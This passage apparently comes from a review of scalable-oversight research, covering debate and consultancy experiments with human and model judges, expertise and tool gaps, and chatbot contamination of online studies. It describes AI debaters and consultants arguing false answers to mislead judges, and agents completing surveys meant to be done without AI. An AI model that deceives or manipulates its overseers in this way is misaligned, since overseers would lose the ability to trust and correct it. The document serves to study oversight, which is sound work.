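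Regression to the mean could account for a large part of the gain. If every judge had guessed afresh after the debate, the group's accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent, which is 8.7 of the 16.3 points. However, only 23 judges changed their answers. Had those 23 been a random selection, 13 or 14 would have moved from wrong to right and 9 or 10 from right to wrong, for a net gain of four. The actual net gain was 15. Judges who started out wrong switched 35 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those who started out right. Regression to the mean alone would not produce so large a difference, so judges evidently did learn something from the debates.

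Including the two discussion groups gives a better estimate. Their 232 members also read a debate and gave a verdict before they talked to anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 judges were right before the debate (48.5 percent) and 190 were right after it (58.6 percent). Because this larger sample began close to 50 percent, regression to the mean can explain little of the gain. If the judges had been guessing after the debate, a result at least as far from 50 percent as 58.6 would occur only about two times in a thousand. Debate seems to help lay judges with such questions, but by about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

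Whether debate helps more than consultancy is less certain. The fact that only one of the two changes was statistically significant doesn't establish a difference between the methods. The final accuracies were 57.6 and 48.8 percent, and with groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Comparing the changes in accuracy makes debate look better, but partly because the debate group happened to start low.

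Ten points is also a small part of the possible improvement. Carro and colleagues had no experts answer the questions, so the ceiling is unknown. If it is 100 percent, the three groups together recovered (58.6 − 48.5) / (100 − 48.5), or about 0.2, of the gap. The share was 0.80 in the debates between people about hidden stories, where judges could rely on quotations that software had checked. Carro and colleagues' judges had no comparable check. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, one side states that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other maintains that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can only decide which side sounds more plausible.

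### How specialist the questions were

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are structurally simple. The questions are difficult because their content is unfamiliar, and none requires a long chain of reasoning. A judge who learns one relevant fact, such as that Concorde carried passengers, can work out the answer. But a judge checking a mathematical proof or a drug trial may accept every separate fact and still miss the faulty step.

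Many of the questions are also easy to look up. A short search would settle whether astronomers have confirmed that planets orbit other stars, whereas even skilled outsiders with web access cannot answer some scientific questions. Part of the judges' handicap therefore comes from the ban on outside sources. The experiment combines an expertise gap with something close to a hidden-text gap, because the judges cannot consult reference works such as an encyclopedia.

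The researchers wrote the statements themselves, taking the true ones from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. At least one general statement is disputable. It was counted as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" and as false that this has not yet happened, but the answer depends on whether a piece of printed tissue counts as an organ. A knowledgeable participant could choose the "false" statement for good reasons and enter the experiment labeled as having an erroneous belief. If some of the specific pairs have the same problem, an honest debater may be defending the weaker case. A few such pairs would not explain an accuracy below 60 percent, but without an expert review nobody knows how many there are.

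One rule may have made the dishonest debater's job harder. Each debater had to argue in line with the general statement behind its answer, so that the two sides could not drift toward the same position in different words. In the supersonic debate, the liar therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed. Without the rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did about it, a smaller lie that would probably be harder to catch. In this respect, the test was milder than one that let the liar choose the easiest falsehood to defend.

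### Beliefs that judges bring with them

People have opinions even about areas of science they know little about, whereas they have none about a fictional character they have never heard of. In the debate group, accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among judges with a true general belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among judges with a false one. Judges with a false belief gained more, but they also had more room to improve, and they were still wrong more often than right after reading both sides.

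Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because familiarity affects this tendency, and they wanted to see how debate works when beliefs are weak. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose COVID-19, on which people held strong views. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were skeptical of it.

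The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had labeled true or false based on journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 consultancies.

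Judges with broadly correct beliefs had little advantage on particular claims. Before the debates, judges with mainstream views were right 64.2 percent of the time and skeptics 62.0 percent. Rahman and colleagues give the example of the true claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. A firm believer in masks could reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks. An experimenter who selects judges by their general opinions therefore can't assume that one group is well informed about the details.

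The consultancy results show how far an adviser could move these judges:

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Incorrect | Same | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Correct | Opposite | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Incorrect | Opposite | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

When a consultant argued for a false answer against a judge who had started with the true one, the judge abandoned the true answer about half the time. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with correct consultants 84 percent of the time and with incorrect ones 63 percent of the time. The judges could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but mostly they followed the consultant. Judges with mainstream beliefs were easier to mislead. After hearing an incorrect consultant who disagreed with them, only 39.5 percent kept their correct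 answer, compared with 60.9 percent of the skeptics.

This helps explain why debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but less than 5 points, and not statistically significant, for skeptics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalize the two groups, but their statistical estimate of how much debate's effect depends on prior belief is also compatible with no dependence. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so a few unusually stubborn or trusting judges could affect a comparison between halves of that group.

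The two studies found fairly similar benefits from debate, about 7 points on COVID-19 and about 10 on the ten scientific topics. Rahman and colleagues had a more reliable answer key and let debaters cite sources. Carro and colleagues had many more judges, each of whom answered independently of earlier sessions.

### Exam questions and an invented language

Another way to find an expertise gap is to ask about so many subjects that nobody knows them all. Bowman and colleagues did this in 2022, alongside their timed reading test, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice exams for high-school, undergraduate and professional students. Participants, who could not search the web, averaged 57.2 percent on their own and 75.4 percent when they could question an AI assistant. The assistant helped them close 55 percent of the gap between their unaided score and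 an estimated expert score of 90 percent. The assistant's best score without them was 65.6 percent.

As in the reading test, the researchers excluded one of five participants for being too good. This person scored 84 percent without help and apparently had a talent for trivia. General-knowledge questions handicap participants unevenly, because one may know law and another chemistry, and the experimenter finds out only afterward.

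That unevenness may also explain much of the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants who ended with the right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. Accuracy was highest when participants asked the assistant nothing. This fits a strategy of answering what they knew and copying the assistant on everything else. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that people copied, but it gives no sign that careful cross-examination produced the gain.

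A rough calculation supports the simpler explanation. Suppose that a participant knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4 = 0.572

and *k* is about 0.43. When asked directly, the assistant was also right 57.2 percent of the time. If the participant answers the known questions and copies the assistant on the others, accuracy should be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

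The participants actually scored 75.4 percent. The calculation assumes that the assistant does equally well on questions the participant knows and doesn't know. If it does worse on questions people find hard, copying would produce a lower score, and some of the gain must have come from questioning the assistant. Still, reaching this score takes little or no ability to detect errors. People who follow this strategy catch the assistant's mistakes only on subjects they already know, and models will make fewer of those mistakes as they improve.

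Lojban, a constructed language, avoids much of this unevenness. Almost everybody is a novice in it, so experimenters need not screen out talented amateurs, and hardly anybody has strong opinions about its grammar. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) includes Lojban in a collection of questions with worked answers, along with surgery, law, science, mathematics and programming. The Lojban part contains 192 answers written by language models. Experts marked individual sentences as correct or flawed and explained the flaws. They considered 120 of the answers, with 1,218 sentences in total, reliable enough to use.

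These annotations provide a ceiling, which the study of ten scientific topics lacks. A single Lojban expert, tested on a sample, found and correctly described the errors in 86.7 percent of flawed sentences. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.6 percent, but the other models tested did much worse, so at the time Lojban left room for sandwiching experiments with most models. But because Lojban has few speakers, novices are easy to find and experts are not, and a ceiling based on one person is not very secure. The gap between models and the expert can also close quickly, as o3's score indicates.

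### Knowing what to doubt

In all of these experiments, the judges lack facts. If that were their only disadvantage, supplying the facts would close the gap. One experiment in the *Confirmation Bias* study tested something close to this by letting lay people do their own research.

The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban translation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, without other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

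GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. After weeks of research, participants answered 74 percent correctly without GPT-4's suggestions and 73 percent with them, so they were no more accurate than if they had copied every GPT-4 answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research even when the answers were wrong, though it rose more when the answers were right.

The participants' explanations suggest why. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as confirmation. Another accepted a wrong answer about hearsay, or secondhand testimony, because the evidence seemed to meet several exceptions to the rule against it. A lawyer would know the conditions of each exception and check the answer against them, whereas the lay researcher looked for reasons to disagree, recognized none, and concluded that there were none.

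An expert has a sense of which claims an argument depends on, which mistakes are common, and what evidence should exist if the conclusion is true. Lists of questions to investigate did not give laypeople that sense. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39 percent of the suggestions would lead a layperson toward the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent. A layperson with six suggestions would have had to know which two or three were worth following.

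Debate offers a partial remedy, because an opponent can tell the judge what to doubt. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates in this study, and they say their results reveal little about stronger methods. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who talked to a weaker model and saw one argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model alone. But neither side could respond to the other, as in the single-turn reading debates.

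Experience with a model can also teach people which of its answers to doubt. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study learned to trust the assistant on historical facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. However, they saw the correct answer after every question, which the overseer of a superhuman model would not. Even with this feedback, their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the task.

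A two-choice test can conceal the problem, because a judge may reject a false answer without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* scores models separately on recognizing that a solution is flawed and on locating the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at sorting correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at locating the flaw. Recchia and colleagues argue that this difference matters for oversight methods meant to scale to harder problems. A judge who rejects an answer because it sounds evasive will fail once a model learns to sound direct, but a judge who has found the faulty step has a reason that doesn't depend on style. Asking lay judges to name the false claim as well as pick the winner would help show whether a debate leads them to find the error or only to react to how the answers sound.

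### From novices to experts

People who oversee advanced AI systems will often be experts. A novice judging an expert's claim is therefore a stand-in for an expert judging a more knowledgeable model's claim. The two situations differ, and not all of the differences favor the expert.

Unlike lay judges, experts already understand the field's concepts. A surgeon who reads a model's surgical plan can follow the vocabulary, recognize an unusual step and think of a test for it. The *Confirmation Bias* study notes that its effect may be weaker with expert judges, who can check claims more easily. If so, experiments with lay people may underestimate what capable overseers could do. A lay judge's ignorance is also easier to fix, since a textbook or a second specialist can supply the missing knowledge. An expert judging a model that has gone beyond the field's knowledge may have no such source to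 consult.

Experts learn what to doubt from mistakes that people make. A model may make different ones, or make an error where no competent human would. There is some evidence that professional training already does not guarantee that a human will judge a model's answers better than another model would. *FindTheFlaws* includes language models' answers to difficult medical questions, with errors that clinicians had identified. A clinician working alone gave a matching description of the error in 34.4 percent of the flawed answers, and the best model did so in 80.4 percent. The researchers chose the questions to be hard, and several clinicians together would probably have done better than one.

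Experts also have more to unlearn, and a specialist with 20 years in a field may dismiss a surprising but correct result. Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about mirror molecules and had no stake in the answer. Those who were less confident at the start appeared to gain slightly more from debate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The COVID-19 study comes closer to the specialist's situation because its judges held strong views. However, strong views don't amount to expertise, and people who doubt a scientific consensus are a poor model of scientists who defend one.

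An expert who knows that a model is usually right may make the opposite error and favor its answer before any debate begins. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy, because expecting the model to give a particular answer can act like advice. In the usual debate experiment, the judge doesn't know which of the assigned answers the model believes, but a real overseer often will.

The gap between a layperson and a debater is also mainly a gap in knowledge, at least on questions this simple. A superhuman model may also reason better, remember more and argue more persuasively. Carro and colleagues note that some of this applies to their own experiment, because Claude Opus 4.5 presumably surpasses the participants in more than factual knowledge. They relate their results to a proposal that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large, but they did not vary the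 gap for human judges. Doing so would require running the same debates with judges ranging from novices through students to specialists, on claims whose truth even the specialists do not yet know.

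## Judges denied calculators, code or web search

A judge can also be at a disadvantage when the model can use a calculator, run code or search the web and the judge has only the arguments to work from. This gap is easier to close than a lack of expertise, since someone can give the judge the tool. Developers already do this for model judges. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a judge to check calculations by running code, and the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that search logs, query tables or check mathematics formally. A tool gap is therefore a lasting problem for oversight only if the judge would still struggle after getting the tool.

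### A calculator for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave the arguing models a calculator but not the judge. They used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one, because its tool use was unreliable. The researchers also chose arguing models stronger than the judge, so the lack of a calculator was not the judge's only disadvantage.

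They compared debate and consultancy with two simpler procedures. In one, the judge answered alone. In the other, which they call "propaganda", the judge read a single argument for one answer and could not ask questions. Propaganda stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

To compare the procedures, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed the agent score difference, which measures how much better an agent does by telling the truth than by lying:

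agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for it. For example, if the judge gives the true answer 0.8 after hearing an honest agent and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a liar, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. A positive difference means that an agent does better by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

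Judge accuracy can be high even when the adviser gains nothing by being honest. If an adviser is honest 90 percent of the time and the judge always believes it, the judge is right 90 percent of the time. But the adviser would be just as persuasive if it lied, so the agent score difference is zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90 percent of a sample of these problems, so a judge that always trusted it would have been very accurate.

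Accuracy is also hard to interpret when the unaided judge is poorly informed. In the debates about hidden stories, for example, the alternatives to debate, consultancy and no help at all, were both weak. The unaided judge's role as a baseline is clearer with the agent score difference. Training against that judge would reward a model for agreeing with whatever the judge already believes. If the judge knows nothing and gives each answer 50 percent, the score difference is zero, and the model gains nothing by being honest.

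The agent score difference does not entirely solve the problem of the uninformed judge, though. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, *p*(false) equals 1 − *p*(true), so the difference rises whenever the judge becomes more accurate. Any improvement that comes from quotations alone therefore still counts as a benefit of debate, although this may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether honest debaters score higher.

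### What the calculator contributed

For the results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. Their formula simplifies to

agent score difference = 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false))

which runs from −2 to 2 and gives 0.4 in the example above. They also scored the judge's own accuracy, weighted by how often an agent seeking approval would choose each answer. A perfect judge scores 0 on this second measure, and one who always says 50 percent scores −0.5.

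| Procedure | Agent score difference | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| One argument ("propaganda") | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

Debate did best, and having two turns or four made no significant difference. But the judge was already good at these problems, so there was little for debate to add. A difference of 1.235 for the judge alone means that it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.81, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 0.85.

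The wrong answers also made the calculator less useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and was told to avoid arithmetic slips, because the debaters would have calculators. It was told to look for conceptual errors instead, such as reading "4 more than last time" as though last time had been 4 more. The arithmetic in a misread problem can be correct, so a calculator would not have helped the judge find the mistake. The averages also pool agents with and without calculators, which hides any effect the tool had. A better test would use problems in which the calculation is the hard part, put the errors in the calculation, and run the same debates for judges with and without a calculator. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest extending the work to code, web search and formal proof checking, where tools should matter more.

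Consultancy did much worse than propaganda, although the main difference was supposed to be that the judge could ask questions in consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the agent left the judge open to manipulation. But the agents' instructions also differed, which may explain some of the drop. Consultants were told that their arguments did not have to be correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge, whereas the other agents were asked to look for a plausible interpretation that would make their answer right.

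In the 2023 experiments with human debaters and hidden stories, judges accepted roughly 88 percent of honest consultants and 40 percent of dishonest ones. Treating these shares as probabilities gives consultancy an agent score difference of about 0.96, compared with about 1.36 for debate and zero for a judge with no help. Consultancy rewarded honesty here, where the judge started with no information, but it undermined a judge who could already solve most of the problems, since a judge with some knowledge of the subject can be talked out of it.

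### When web search is enough

Web search can help a judge far more than a calculator can, but only on some questions. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested people without specialist training on British government public health guidance, allowing them search engines but no AI tools and encouraging them to spend no more than two minutes per question. They answered 88 percent of 600 questions correctly, against an estimated maximum of 97 percent. Removing search would probably create a sizable gap that an overseer could mostly close by restoring it.

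David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA in 2023 so that web search would not be enough to answer its questions. Specialists wrote the 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field averaged more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and got 34 percent right. Specialists who held or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

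Guessing would produce 25 percent, so the outsiders' own knowledge and half an hour of searching together gained them nine points, about 0.18 of the distance between guessing and the specialists' higher score ((34 − 25) / (74 − 25)). The answer to a question about health guidance is usually on a web page that a layperson can understand. A GPQA question requires several steps of scientific reasoning, and someone who can't identify them won't know what to search for. The lay researchers who checked GPT-4's answers on law and surgery had the same difficulty.

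These questions are no longer hard for models. Most evaluators use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, on which GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page for the same reason.

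Artificial Analysis quotes the 34 and 65 percent figures for Diamond, but they describe the full set. Outsiders should do even worse on Diamond, which contains only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The best models therefore outscore a skilled outsider with web access by more than 60 points, and an experimenter doesn't have to withhold anything to create that gap. But models now outscore the specialists too, so the specialists can no longer serve as the more capable group in a sandwiching experiment, and the models can be checked only against the answer key.

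### Letting an AI do the searching

An AI system can search on the judge's behalf, and the judge can work from what it finds. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific decided whether each of 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers was factually accurate. Specially trained raters had provided the correct labels. The Prolific raters could search the web themselves in every condition.

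The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict among the properly formatted outputs. They treated the share of those outputs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1 percent, and the majority verdict of several raters on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 percent, better than either achieved alone.

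Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance, each with different raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters did as follows:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
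| The above with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The figure of about 45 percent can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Similarly, in the debates about hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately from the quotations alone than from the quotations and arguments together.

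The fact-checks with opposite verdicts were a simple form of debate. They did not make raters rely too much on the AI, but they did not improve raters' accuracy either. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and many raters may have ignored the two fact-checks because they were twice as long as any other kind of assistance.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the table suggests. The *p*-value was 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no help. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a *p*-value this low about one time in five. A follow-up with more ratings per sentence supports the result, with the combined system's accuracy rising from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join, so practice may account for some of the gain.

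With practice, unaided individual raters became more accurate, judging 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly in a later round, up from 75.1 percent. Quotations no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. Assistance that helps novices may therefore be useless or harmful to more experienced judges. An experiment with first-time participants could overstate how much the same assistance would help professional overseers.

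### Keeping chatbots out

To measure what a tool contributes, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use it. This has become hard to ensure because search engines now display AI-written answers and anyone can open a chatbot in another window. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, warns that participants with ordinary internet access may get AI help through a search engine. They may also use a chatbot after hours or learn something from a participant who was allowed to use one.

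Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. They had the internet-only group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. They also logged every use of a model on their own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most participants on the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for performance.

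Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, enforced the rule more strictly in a laboratory trial with 153 people. Participants could go online only with laptops the researchers supplied. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked language models on both the laptops and the network, and also blocked email and messaging. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

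Researchers who recruit judges online have far less control. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in mid-2025 and logged what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk as probable users of a language model. The early studies with hurried readers recruited their judges on Mechanical Turk in 2022, before chatbots were widely available. If those studies were repeated there today, the results would be hard to trust.

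Estimates of AI use on Prolific vary with the definition. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45 percent of participants in a pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is closer to an upper limit, since people also copy text for innocent reasons. Xu and Malkin flagged only participants who copied or pasted repeatedly or admitted to using AI.

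The available countermeasures are weak:

- Asking participants not to use AI coincided with a fall from 8 to 0 percent on Prolific, but with about 50 people per group this could be chance. Rilla and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which up to 24 percent used a language model despite such a request. Some researchers surveyed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worry that a warning may even give people the idea.
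- Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers.
- Rilla and colleagues combined tests for automated programs, a hidden instruction that only a machine would read, and a block on pasting. They still received identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had passed every check.

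A participant might also hand the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser. Xu and Malkin tried three such agents in February 2026. Gemini refused to fill in the survey at all. Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts but always refused the version that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts.

Chatbot use is even harder to detect in oversight experiments, because judges usually choose between two answers and state their confidence. A judge can photograph the question, ask a chatbot and click on its answer without pasting anything. Carro and colleagues found that lay judges became more accurate after debates, but they relied on an instruction not to consult outside sources, and a chatbot could easily answer many of their questions. Before the debates, their judges' accuracy was close to guessing, which suggests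 that few cheated at that stage.

Suppose that a share *u* of judges secretly use a chatbot that is right with probability *m*, and that the others are right with probability *b*. The experimenter then measures

accuracy = (1 − *u*) × *b* + *u* × *m*

If judges without a debate are right 50 percent of the time on their own, but 24 percent of them cheat by using a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, their measured accuracy is 60.8 percent. If debate raises honest judges' accuracy to 70 percent and the same share of judges cheats in both groups, the measured benefit of debate is 15.2 points instead of 20. If only the judges without a debate cheat, because they have no other help, the measured benefit is 9.2 points.

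Cheating doesn't always raise accuracy, however. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the chatbot users had AI write their text answers and then clicked through the other questions carelessly.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by supervising judges in person, or by asking about an invented world whose description they never publish. Judges can't get the answer from a chatbot that hasn't seen the description, but they can still use it to assess which side of a debate sounds more convincing.

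## Weaker models as judges, with and without hidden text

A model judge costs far less than a human one and can't secretly consult a chatbot. In the 2023 debates between people, 19 participants took several months to complete 250 sessions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models for all the arguing and judging, which took about five million model responses.

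Using a model as the judge also makes the gap adjustable. An experimenter can widen the gap by switching to a weaker judge while keeping the same debaters and questions, whereas a study with people would need a new group of participants.

An experimenter who uses a weaker model as the judge has to assume that the gap between it and a stronger model is roughly like the gap between a person and a superhuman model, and that the weaker model makes mistakes for similar reasons to a person. Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation of their study, and say it is uncertain whether people will be able to follow a superhuman model's arguments. They used model judges to save money and speed up research, but imagined people doing the judging when a developer aligns a model in practice.

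### Nine tasks and four judges

The study compared a hidden-text gap and a model-strength gap under the same rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in all the main experiments. The weakest judge was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, and Gemini Pro 1.0, from Google, were better and about equal to each other. The fourth judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, which had no disadvantage in ability. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced each question to two answers:

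| Task | What the judge must decide | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | What happens in a long story | The story |
| BoolQ | Whether a factual statement is true | A Wikipedia article |
| GPQA with explanation | A graduate-level science question | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | A graduate-level science question | Nothing |
| MMLU | An exam question in one of many subjects | Nothing |
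| TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common misconception | Nothing |
| GSM8K as code | Which of two programs solves a school mathematics problem | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical reasoning is correct | Nothing |
| MMMU | A college-level question with an image | Nothing |

Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The debater wrote four versions of each turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, each question was used twice, with the adviser assigned the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. Judges also answered every question alone. On the three tasks with a hidden text, they answered again while able to read the text.

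Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy method to beat, since the adviser is wrong half the time. The comparison with a judge working alone is more demanding, and here the results depended on the gap:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden text | Debate with no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
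| GPT-3.5 | Better than alone | Better than alone (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better than alone | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better than alone | Worse than alone |

The right-hand column covers the five tasks without images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the image questions had no weaker judge. Debate made no significant difference on those questions (*p* = 0.11).

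When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four judges did better when they could read the text themselves than when they relied on a debate about it. This was true even for Gemma 7B, although the two debaters were much stronger models. An overseer whose only disadvantage is not having a document should therefore ask to read it.

An overseer who is less capable than the model has no such remedy, and the evidence for that case comes from only two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Kenton and colleagues regard these two as the most informative. They consider Gemma 7B too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro has no capability gap to overcome. They conclude that debate has a small benefit or none. If debate had no effect on either judge and the two tests were independent, there would still be about a one in fourteen chance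 of at least one *p*-value of 0.037 or lower.

The tests also pool the five tasks. Kenton and colleagues chart each task separately, but a single task has too few questions to reveal a modest effect. With 128 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for an accuracy near 70 percent is about plus or minus eight points.

Debate could work just as well on these tasks and still produce a small gain, because there may have been less to gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 84 percent of the questions without a hidden text. If a weaker judge got 76 percent right alone, the gap would be eight points, and a debate that recovered a quarter of it would add only two. With a hidden text, the judge starts much lower, so recovering the same share would add many more points.

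### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Comparing story questions with logic puzzles changes the subject as well as the capability gap. GPQA is the only task that Kenton and colleagues ran both with and without hidden text. In the ordinary version, the debaters and the judge see the same question and answers. In the hidden-text version, the debaters also see an expert's explanation of the correct answer and can use verified quotations from it.

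A judge working alone faces the same task in both versions, so the baseline is the same. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of debates must come from the explanation. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of gap.

The explanation widens the gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, but it also tells them the answer to a question they might have gotten wrong. A debater assigned the correct answer, who might otherwise defend it badly because they don't know why it is correct, can quote an expert's reasoning. The dishonest debater must build a case from a text that explains why the other side is right. Kenton and colleagues say that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler, though still hard enough for the models of 2024. The judge may therefore find the task easier when the debaters have the explanation, even though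 the information gap is wider.

Their significance tests combine each version of GPQA with other tasks, so the results in the table are for groups of tasks, not GPQA alone. Other attempts at GPQA without an explanation have failed. Khan and colleagues reported one failure, and *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 follow-up, reported another with stronger debaters and a judge not trained to judge debates.

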